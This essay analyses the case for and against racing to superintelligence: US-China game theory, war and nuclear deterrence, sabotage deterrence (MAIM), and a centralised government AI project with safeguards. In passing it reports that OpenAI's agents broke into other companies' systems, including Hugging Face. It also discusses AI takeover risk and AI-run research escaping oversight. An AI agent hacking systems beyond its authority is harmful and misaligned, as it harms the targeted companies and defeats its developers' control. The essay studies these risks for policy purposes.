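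Anthropic is therefore the better test, and so far it has not slowed down much, if at all. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, using data from mid-August to late October. Amodei's essay appeared during that period, on September 12. Amodei never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. The essay commits the company only to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on speed would come next, by agreement among companies in democratic countries, and some forms of agreement would need the government's help. In a later essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

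Several rivals welcomed the proposal. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed that development should be slower, and Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. But he stressed that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that others do the same, The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports.

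The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving, since a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Sacks's challenge is fair, because if the two companies are as far ahead as they appear to be, they could slow down together for a while before anyone overtook them. But competition law does not clearly allow such an agreement, which weakens his challenge. Amodei doubts that the law allows it, while Altman seems less worried.

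Trump rejected the idea, saying that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). This is a serious problem for the argument from a lead, because the argument requires the American government to be willing to give up some of its lead, which Trump wants to protect. Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*). The few months that might allow a pause have become a reason to hurry, and companies also cite them when they lobby against regulation.

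In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington on which several people said they would be more comfortable with pacing if the United States were further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without an agreed figure, people can always argue for getting a bit further ahead first. A government could make its intention to pause more believable by announcing in advance which capabilities would trigger a pause and how many months of its lead it would give up.

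Fear seems to have done more than a comfortable lead to persuade people to slow down. In January 2026 Amodei said the United States couldn't slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Eight months later he was calling for a slowdown, although the American lead hadn't obviously grown. He says he changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

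Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing can weaken the ability to halt AI development. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are useful only if someone can stop development when a model fails. A country that gets ahead by removing every rule that might delay its companies could have a long lead when AI becomes dangerous but no practical way to use that lead to pause development.

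### Will China race whatever America does?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a game in which two countries each choose to race or hold back. One country's payoffs are below, along with the changes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

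With the original payoffs, racing is a country's better choice whatever its rival does. The revised payoff for mutual racing is lower because it makes several disasters more likely, including a war to stop the leader, and solving the technical problem of controlling AI would prevent only some of them. The revised payoff for racing alone is also lower, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. For example, a country whose AI is at level 30 on some scale might overwhelm a country at level 15, but not one at level 29.

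They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but in the revised table racing is still never worse than holding back. It gives the same payoff if the rival holds back and a better one if the rival races. The case for restraint depends on their further claim that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the table's numbers are taken literally and racing makes the rival certain to race, which gives a payoff of 1. Holding back is then better if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back too.

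In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the many models that developers published openly. Their claim is harder to believe in late 2026. NDTV quotes Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, as saying that the United States and China both regard AI as one of their most important areas of competition, if not the most important. Still, American progress helped create the rival that is now cited as a reason for more American progress. According to AI Under Heaven, a person familiar with DeepSeek said that the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

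One objection is that the rival exists now, whoever inspired it, and might keep racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. But they say human extinction could be far worse than domination by an adversary, which would count against racing even in that case. They prefer an agreement with checks and penalties strong enough to deter cheating.

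Amodei also wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments eventually, but trying to keep the largest possible lead could get in the way. Jiang Tianjiao, a Fudan University researcher whom NDTV also quotes, says China would want the United States to lift "containment measures" such as export controls. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's whole proposal as an attempt to hold China back, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A growing lead might even provoke an attack.

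### What would a Chinese lead change?

The United States could lose markets, influence and military security if China led in AI, but a Chinese lead would be an existential catastrophe only if it resulted in something permanent, such as a world dictatorship or AI that nobody can control. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI powerful enough for that.

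Which country leads in AI affects the risk of losing control of it mainly through how careful that country is. Western researchers have done most of the work on AI that turns against its developers, so China might well take fewer precautions if it led. Its lead would probably also be narrow, since it would have come from behind, and both countries would then be under pressure to rush. Which country leads matters more directly for the risk of permanent tyranny. A one-party state that already censors and monitors its citizens seems more likely than a country with contested elections to make tyranny permanent, though either could.

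The benefit of acceleration depends heavily on the size of this difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of existential catastrophe is 20% if the United States is ahead when superintelligence arrives and 30% if China is. If acceleration raises the chance of an American lead from 80% to 90%, the total risk falls from 22% to 21%. Haste would outweigh that benefit if it added more than one percentage point to the risk whichever country led. If a Chinese lead meant certain catastrophe, the same change would lower the risk from 36% to 28%, and a lot of haste might be worthwhile. People who favour racing on these grounds need to believe that the difference in risk is closer to the second case, or that acceleration is much more likely to change who leads than these numbers assume.

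In *Winning the power to lose* (KatjaGrace, 2025), the AI researcher Katja Grace compares people who succeed in speeding up AI to a dog that escapes its owner and runs onto a road. The dog got what it wanted, but whether it is better off depends on the traffic. Grace was writing about the dispute between accelerationists and their critics, but the comparison also fits countries, because the first country to build an AI gains nothing from being first if that AI escapes human control.

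It fits less well if AI stays under control. A commenter, YonatanK, objected that Grace ignores the possibility that some accelerationists might "run away with the whole game". Who wins would then matter a great deal, which is the best reason to care about a lead.

Other commenters doubted that everyone wants the same outcome. Adam Kaufman pointed out that some people would accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of superintelligence that shares human aims. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards acceleration, gave more weight to the people who would die of old age while waiting for better medicine. He put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much, because safety research depends on building and using AI.

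Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied that a two-year pause could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, or perhaps a third. The pause would have to come when AI could do all the work relevant to safety, and people could keep using existing AI during it. If Barnett is right, a lead has little value for safety however the leader uses it. Greenblatt's estimate would make the pause extremely valuable, but two years is more than twice the most generous current estimate of the American lead. The United States could safely pause that long only if China paused too or fell much further behind.

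## Would a faster race make war between great powers less likely?

In "Racing Toward Clarity", a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the risk of war is a reason to develop AI faster. Kreps thinks the danger lies mainly in the years before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. A quick advance that others can observe would shorten that period. Many people instead favor going slowly, because a country that pulls far ahead in AI might frighten its rival into attacking.

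### Misjudgement before AGI

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. A state that arms to protect itself can make its neighbours feel less safe, because they can't tell whether it is preparing to defend or to attack. They arm too, which alarms the first state, and eventually each side may decide to fight now rather than face a stronger enemy later.

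According to Kreps, AI makes this worse because it is harder to observe than missiles. An important advance may be code and data on a private company's computers. Since companies do most AI development, a commercial decision could set off a crisis that no government intended.

Kreps also hopes that governments could use AGI to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If several countries tested their forecasts in similar ways, their leaders would enter a crisis with similar expectations. Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that any AI could predict whether a crisis will end in war, because the outcome depends on a huge number of small events that nobody can observe. Probability estimates might still be useful, but it would be hard to judge their accuracy with so few past cases to check them against. A government would be especially unlikely to trust an enemy's forecast.

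The case for speed therefore rests mostly on shortening the period of uncertainty, which is the argument about state risk applied to war. Suppose the uncertainty causes a 0.5% chance of war each year (an invented figure). The chance of war over 20 years is then about 9.5%. If faster progress cuts the period to 10 years, the chance falls to about 4.9%.

### If AGI is close or progress is hidden

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is only two years away, halving the wait lowers the chance of war from 1% to 0.5%, so even a small increase in danger from the rush would cancel the benefit. Fearon finds it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising, because they make panicked responses more likely. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can step in, as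 automated trading systems did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

The uncertainty might not end when AGI arrives. If superintelligence is likely to follow soon after, governments would start guessing how close their rivals were to building it.

Kreps also assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments and rival companies can see published test results, the computing power behind a training run and similar signs of progress. That assumption looks weak in late 2026. Outsiders disagree widely about how far the United States leads China, and Anthropic has kept much of METR's best evidence out of public view. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy. They add that nobody can count AI the way spies count aircraft, so two countries could go to war, each confident of winning.

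Without transparency, a faster race makes the problem Kreps describes worse, because a rival's AI could change more between reliable observations. Transparency would provide much of the benefit even in a slower race. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, but admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up alone. None of these measures requires a faster race, and a slower one would give governments more time to negotiate them.

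### When the loser can see what is coming

Kreps treats uncertainty as the main cause of war, but a state might also attack because it understands its situation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two premises that supporters of an American race to superintelligence already accept: the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care above all about survival. If both premises hold, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence, since it could end their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They would have a strong reason to stop it before it was finished.

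Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government might try something short of full nuclear war, such as cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even a small nuclear strike, if it expected the fighting to stay limited. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their paper, describes China as having to choose between permanent subordination and military action.

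Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger, and find problems with all of them. First, its adversaries might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then they wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. Second, the United States could try to hide its progress, but its data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers would reveal a project of that size. Third, China might not attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States any spare time for safety.

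Better security against theft would make an American lead more useful, but it could also make that lead more dangerous. China has less reason to attack if it can keep up by stealing American models. If theft becomes impossible, an attack may be the only way left for China to avoid defeat.

This argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage, such as Aschenbrenner, who thinks superintelligence will bring complete military dominance. Kreps, who wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon, can reject that premise.

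War is far from certain even with a decisive advantage at stake. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that an attack might not destroy a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over computer research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

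Rendall and colleagues think a country would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. That is very close to the fast and visible progress that Kreps recommends. Seeing this progress calms a country if it finds it has little to fear, but could provoke it if it finds it is about to lose everything. The effect of a faster race therefore depends a lot on whether AI could leave a nuclear power defenceless.

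### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence works because a country can still destroy its attacker's cities after suffering a nuclear attack. Fearon argues that AI would end deterrence only if it made possible either a strike that eliminates an enemy's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them, and considers both unlikely, even with superintelligence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If it needed 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance of all of them working would be only 37%. Backup systems would improve those odds, but the defender could worsen them with decoys, or by putting submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that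 hunt them. The defender could also protect itself from hackers by disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

A perfect missile shield would face similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country could smuggle small bombs in along drug-trafficking routes or hide them on the seabed.

An economic boom wouldn't end deterrence either. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons protect it from invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

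If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack an American AI project, but the United States also has less reason to race, since coming second would not put it at China's mercy.

Fearon's countermeasures take time, and a fast race might weaken a country's deterrent before the country could adapt. Fearon concedes that this could lead to a dangerous arms race, and that in a severe crisis each side might strike for fear that the other was about to. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what superintelligence couldn't do, and they compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their doubt is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it doesn't make a disarming strike likely.

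Leaders might also attack because they wrongly believed their deterrent was about to fail. In the same collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than how close it is or what it can do. Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, with disastrous results, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate.

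Mueller does not predict a war, though, because deterrence usually works and leaders tend to avoid large risks they recognise. China might even be content to let the Americans make the breakthroughs, then steal them and put them to better use.

Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would give it. Companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it, and Trump's slogan about winning AI is close to the message Mueller warns against. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient so that an attacker would have less to gain. But spare data centres and stronger defences cost money and can slow development, so a country racing as fast as it could would be tempted to do without them.

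### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use the temptation to attack to promote stability. A country that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten other countries, so they have a reason to sabotage the project, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains. If every government knows this, perhaps none will try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

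The threats could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, would direct them mainly at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human oversight. They also want governments to discuss where the limits lie, let others verify what they are doing, and avoid shielding their projects from sabotage in ways that suggest they are preparing to rush ahead. The scheme does not support a faster race, because a country that tried to rush ahead would become the target.

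Nuclear deterrence threatens an attacker with something far worse than giving up the attack, but MAIM may not. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth *V* to a country, and its rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project. If sabotage costs no more than halting, the country should go ahead, because it still has a 10% chance of success. Sabotage would need to impose an extra penalty *P* such that

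0.9 × P > 0.1 × V,

which means that *P* has to be more than a ninth of *V*. That is a very large penalty if the prize is domination of the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a country it didn't stop. That country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals.

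MAIM also requires governments to notice when a rival crosses the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's designers acknowledge. AI-assisted research is already hard to distinguish from fully automated research at a company like Anthropic, where AI seems to drive much of the progress. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that the final stage might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

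Governments with poor information about their rivals' AI projects may also attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a doctrine that made sabotage seem normal could still make mistaken attacks more common.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. A government would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing. Developers can't simply leave their projects easy to sabotage, because they need much of the same protection against theft.

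In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats. Katzke and Futerman also favour mutual restraint. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one in two.

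Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect if both governments think a race would be far worse than an agreement, but Trump evidently doesn't think it would be.

### Did the American nuclear lead bring stability?

Thanks to a fast wartime project, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it stayed ahead for many years afterwards. If a quick and obvious lead calms rivals, it should have done so then.

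The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviets tested their own bomb a year later, after receiving secrets from inside the Manhattan Project. The Korean War began in 1950. When the Cuban missile crisis began in 1962, the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. President John F. Kennedy still put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers.

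Kreps blames the crises of these years on uncertainty, which fits only part of the history. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Satellite photographs had largely settled the question by the autumn of 1961, when American officials announced that the United States was well ahead. The most dangerous crisis came a year later, and greater clarity about who was ahead may have helped to cause it, since one likely reason the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba was to make up for being behind.

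The same history also counts against the simplest version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, because the Soviet Union responded to the American lead by spying and building its own bomb rather than attacking. However, Soviet forces could hardly have reached American laboratories in 1945, while China could hit American data centres today. The United States didn't attack either, although Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for a preventive strike and later American plans against China's bomb.

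The Cold War nuclear rivalry became more stable once both sides had weapons that could survive an attack and had learned to communicate. Brundage notes that governments set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis. That crisis came 17 years after the first bomb, and governments might have only months to learn the equivalent lessons about AI. The Soviet Union could also restore the balance by building enough bombs of its own. A country that fell behind in AI could also restore the balance if Fearon is right about deterrence, but not if superintelligence brings a permanent advantage.

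### War as a disaster and as a reason to hurry

A war between great powers would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that 5% of such wars were. In the earlier example, cutting the period of uncertainty from 20 years to 10 lowered the chance of war by 4.6 percentage points, which would lower existential risk by only about 0.2 points. If speeding up AI that much added more than 0.2 points to the risk of losing control of it, existential risk would rise, even if Kreps is right that speed prevents wars.

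Fear of a rival may matter more than war itself, because it can lead a government to take risks with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Arthur Compton took the opposite view when physicists wondered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

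Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it is rational for a state to risk building superintelligence. American officials think there is a 10% chance that their superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so they go ahead and accept the smaller risk.

The same decision can be bad for humanity. If a Chinese system had the same 10% chance of escaping, the overall chance of losing control would be 2% if the United States held back and 10% if it went ahead. Holding back would also leave an 18% chance that China built superintelligence and kept control of it. Going ahead would lower existential risk only if that outcome had at least a 44% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, even assuming no danger of tyranny in America.

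A war could slow AI development or speed it up. A war over Taiwan might delay it for years by destroying chip factories. But a government at war would probably be less willing to pause, share safety research or admit foreign inspectors, and might start a crash programme with whatever chips it had left.

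## Would one government project be safer than several companies?

A government could take over AI development even in peacetime. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would do so once officials understood what the companies were building. "The Project", his chapter on this in *Situational Awareness*, is still the best-known argument for a single American project.

He thinks the government is more likely to work with AI laboratories through defence contracts or a joint venture, as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, than to make the researchers government employees. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This would still count as a centralised project.

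### A prediction with dates

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that a government project will happen, but leaves open whether it will be any good. He also argues that a project would be better than leaving superintelligence to start-ups, but that could be false even if his prediction comes true.

He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He also expected AI to be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

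So far, Aschenbrenner's predictions about the technology have been more accurate than those about the government. He predicted frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking important systems on its own, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. AI has also begun to speed up AI research. But by December 2026 no leading laboratories had merged into a national effort, and the White House's main new body was a task force with 120 days to write a report. Aschenbrenner did expect the government to respond late and clumsily, as it did to Covid, and his dates run to the end of 2028, so it is too early to call his prediction about the government wrong.

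### What could a government do that companies can't?

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. If stealing the leading model became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, a private company probably couldn't prevent it. Researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and data centres would need physical protection. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already. If so, American caution would reduce the risk much less, because whoever steals a model may not be cautious. But the government could help three companies with security as well as it could help one project.

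He also wants what he calls a sane chain of command. The head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The American military could already seize power, but it is restrained by laws, courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders, though AI that replaced those officers would weaken this restraint. Companies' own safeguards have a poor record. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

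The nuclear chain of command has lasted for decades, but it has the narrower job of letting the president order a launch within minutes. Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to train further is a slow technical judgement, and no government has a tested chain of command for making it.

A single project could also delay for safety without first persuading American rivals to do the same. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to postpone a training run by three months because of ambiguous warning signs, just as they learn that China has stolen the current model. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he is confident that start-ups would handle it worse. The current president's insistence on staying ahead suggests that a government project might never delay.

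Finally, he wants the United States to stop superintelligence from spreading. Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to attack them. One of his models is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has worked fairly well but came late. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, and five countries had tested bombs by the time the treaty opened for signature in 1968. This policy also doesn't require a merger, since the United States already restricts exports of AI chips while private companies build the models.

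### Is centralisation coming anyway?

Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is inevitable, it should start early, to leave time to improve security and build a merged laboratory that functions. In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson agree with this reasoning but don't believe that centralisation is inevitable, and they respond to three arguments that it is.

One argument for expecting a single developer is that training will become too expensive for more than one. Rising costs do reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI costs $100 billion and total sales are $300 billion regardless of the number of firms, three equal firms could each cover their costs. Competition law also works against a monopoly.

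A second argument is that the first company to automate AI research will get so far ahead that only one project matters. Hadshar and Davidson would require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals a model trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). This could work, but only if the government could still enforce rules against what might be the most powerful company in the world.

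The third is that governments will insist on controlling anything so important to national security. They will certainly want to be involved, but they can do that through contracts and partnerships. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that AGI may be less like a bomb than a general supply of intelligence used in thousands of different products. A government could then keep its military uses of AI secret without owning the AI companies, just as an air force can keep the design of a stealth aircraft secret without owning every company that makes aluminium.

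Believing that a project is inevitable can also help bring it about, because officials who think they have no choice won't spend much time on the alternatives. It is sensible to prepare for a project even if it is only fairly likely, but its likelihood is not a good reason to start one.

### Racing at home and with China

The clearest safety benefit of merging Western AI companies into one project is that it would end the race between them. But regulation might achieve much of that benefit, and Hadshar and Davidson add that teams inside one project could still compete with each other.

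The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, putting existing computing power under one organisation would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. A full national effort could manage a run of 3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027 instead of the end of the decade, and would cost a smaller share of the economy each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than a 3,000th of that. But if better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, as Kaplan reports, a huge increase in computing power might improve models less than one would expect from these numbers.

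A merged project might also be badly run. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and which experiments to fund, so two organisations with the same chips can get very different results. When several companies compete, the best-run one can pull ahead, but a single project gets only one try. If the quality of management were pure luck, the best of five companies would have a five-in-six chance of being better run than a single project. Government salaries and procurement rules would probably raise that chance. However, being slower would not by itself make the project less safe.

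If China reacted by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, the American lead could stay the same or shrink. Hadshar and Davidson also worry that, even with a longer lead, pausing at the dangerous moment could become politically harder if the government had created the project to beat China.

### One target or several?

Merging the companies into one government project would give thieves one very tempting target instead of several lesser ones. The government would probably protect it better than companies protect themselves, but serious attacks might come earlier. The project could also have so many staff and buildings that it offered more ways in than several smaller companies.

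The main reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Each additional project with the same capabilities also adds people who could leak secrets or spy. Suppose that three companies each have a 10% chance, independently, of having their best model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would be safer from theft if its own chance of being robbed were below 27%.

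This reply is strongest when the companies are equally advanced. If the company with the weakest security is also a year behind, stealing its model gives China little that it couldn't soon build itself. A year-old model might still be dangerous enough for terrorists, so that company's security matters more for keeping AI from them. Hadshar and Davidson similarly think a merger would be more likely to keep dangerous AI from small groups than from China, which has the skill to defeat strong defences and would have even more reason to try.

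Security is a point in favour of merging, but how much it counts depends on whether the government could make several companies as secure as one project. Hadshar and Davidson think it could, and say they would reconsider if it couldn't.

### Why Forethought leans against it

Companies that compete have a strong reason to sell their best AI widely and cheaply, which a single project would lack. People outside the project would have less access to advanced AI, leaving them weaker relative to whoever ran it. The project could license its models to many companies. In one design, it would handle only the first stage of training and safety tests, and other firms would turn its models into products. But officials could reverse these policies later, whereas a company that stops selling loses customers to its rivals.

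Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising AI development is "probably net bad". They don't think it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much, they can't tell whether it would help or hurt in the race with China, and they are fairly sure it would concentrate power, which could end in a permanent dictatorship. They call the overall effect very unclear because they don't know the size of any of these effects and several could go either way.

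Their conclusion also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Both put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that merging would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth but add two percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks the chance of a takeover is 10% would expect merging to reduce it by only one point, which is less than the added risk of dictatorship. Someone who thinks it is 50% would expect a reduction of five points and should want the merger. People may therefore disagree about centralisation even if they agree about how governments work.

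A group of countries could run the project instead. Aschenbrenner wants to include allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might become something like a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to lead it, under an arrangement with a fixed end. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, pooling countries' resources could allow a longer pause, but more bureaucracy could make the project fall behind or become incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. More participants would also make secrets harder to keep.

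### What the Manhattan Project achieved

Supporters of a single project often cite the Manhattan Project, which started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb in 1939. As *Situational Awareness* recounts, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full effort began only in December 1941. The project tested a bomb about three and a half years later.

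Central command made a large difference during those years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could pay for several methods of enriching uranium at once without knowing which would work. When physicists found in 1944 that their simplest bomb design would fail with plutonium, the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised around another design within weeks. A single AI project could also back several lines of safety research at once.

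The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, an ally at the time. German physicists held by the British in August 1945 were astonished to hear about Hiroshima. But the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, among others, had passed the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. The Soviets still needed four years, mainly because they had to produce the plutonium. A government that stole a finished AI model could use it as soon as it had enough chips, so an AI project with the same security would lose much more from a leak than the Manhattan Project did.

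Secrecy also caused safety problems. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge were storing material in ways that could have set off a nuclear reaction, because nobody had told them what it was for. Feynman had to insist that they be told. Researchers on a secret AI project could miss a danger for the same reason if the team that saw the warning signs wasn't allowed to talk to the team that would recognise them.

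Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb ten weeks later. This shows how easily a new purpose can replace the old one, though it isn't a clear case of a project outliving its purpose, because Japan was still fighting. An AI project set up to beat China might not stop if China turned out to be far behind.

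Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that several scientists later blamed the Manhattan Project's lack of caution on exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress. Four physicists advised the Interim Committee, the civilian body that considered how the government should use the bomb, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. Other scientists protested in the Franck Report and in a petition by Leo Szilard, but the bombing went ahead.

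### Safeguards, and who would enforce them

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project is a good idea, and asks instead how to make one less dangerous. The main proposals are these:

| Safeguard | How it would work | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run; longer pauses need more senior approval | The board, or the president |
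| Checkpoints | Staff must present evidence of safety before and after the first stage of training, before using a model internally and before giving it new permissions | A supermajority of the board |
| Audit | Specialists check whether the project follows its own rules | Possibly a special inspector general |
| Risk estimates | A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint | The board, which uses the estimates |
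| Intelligence on rivals | Analysts who don't build AI judge how close China is | An office outside the development teams |
| Limits on automated research | A cap on how far AI may speed up the project's own work | The board |

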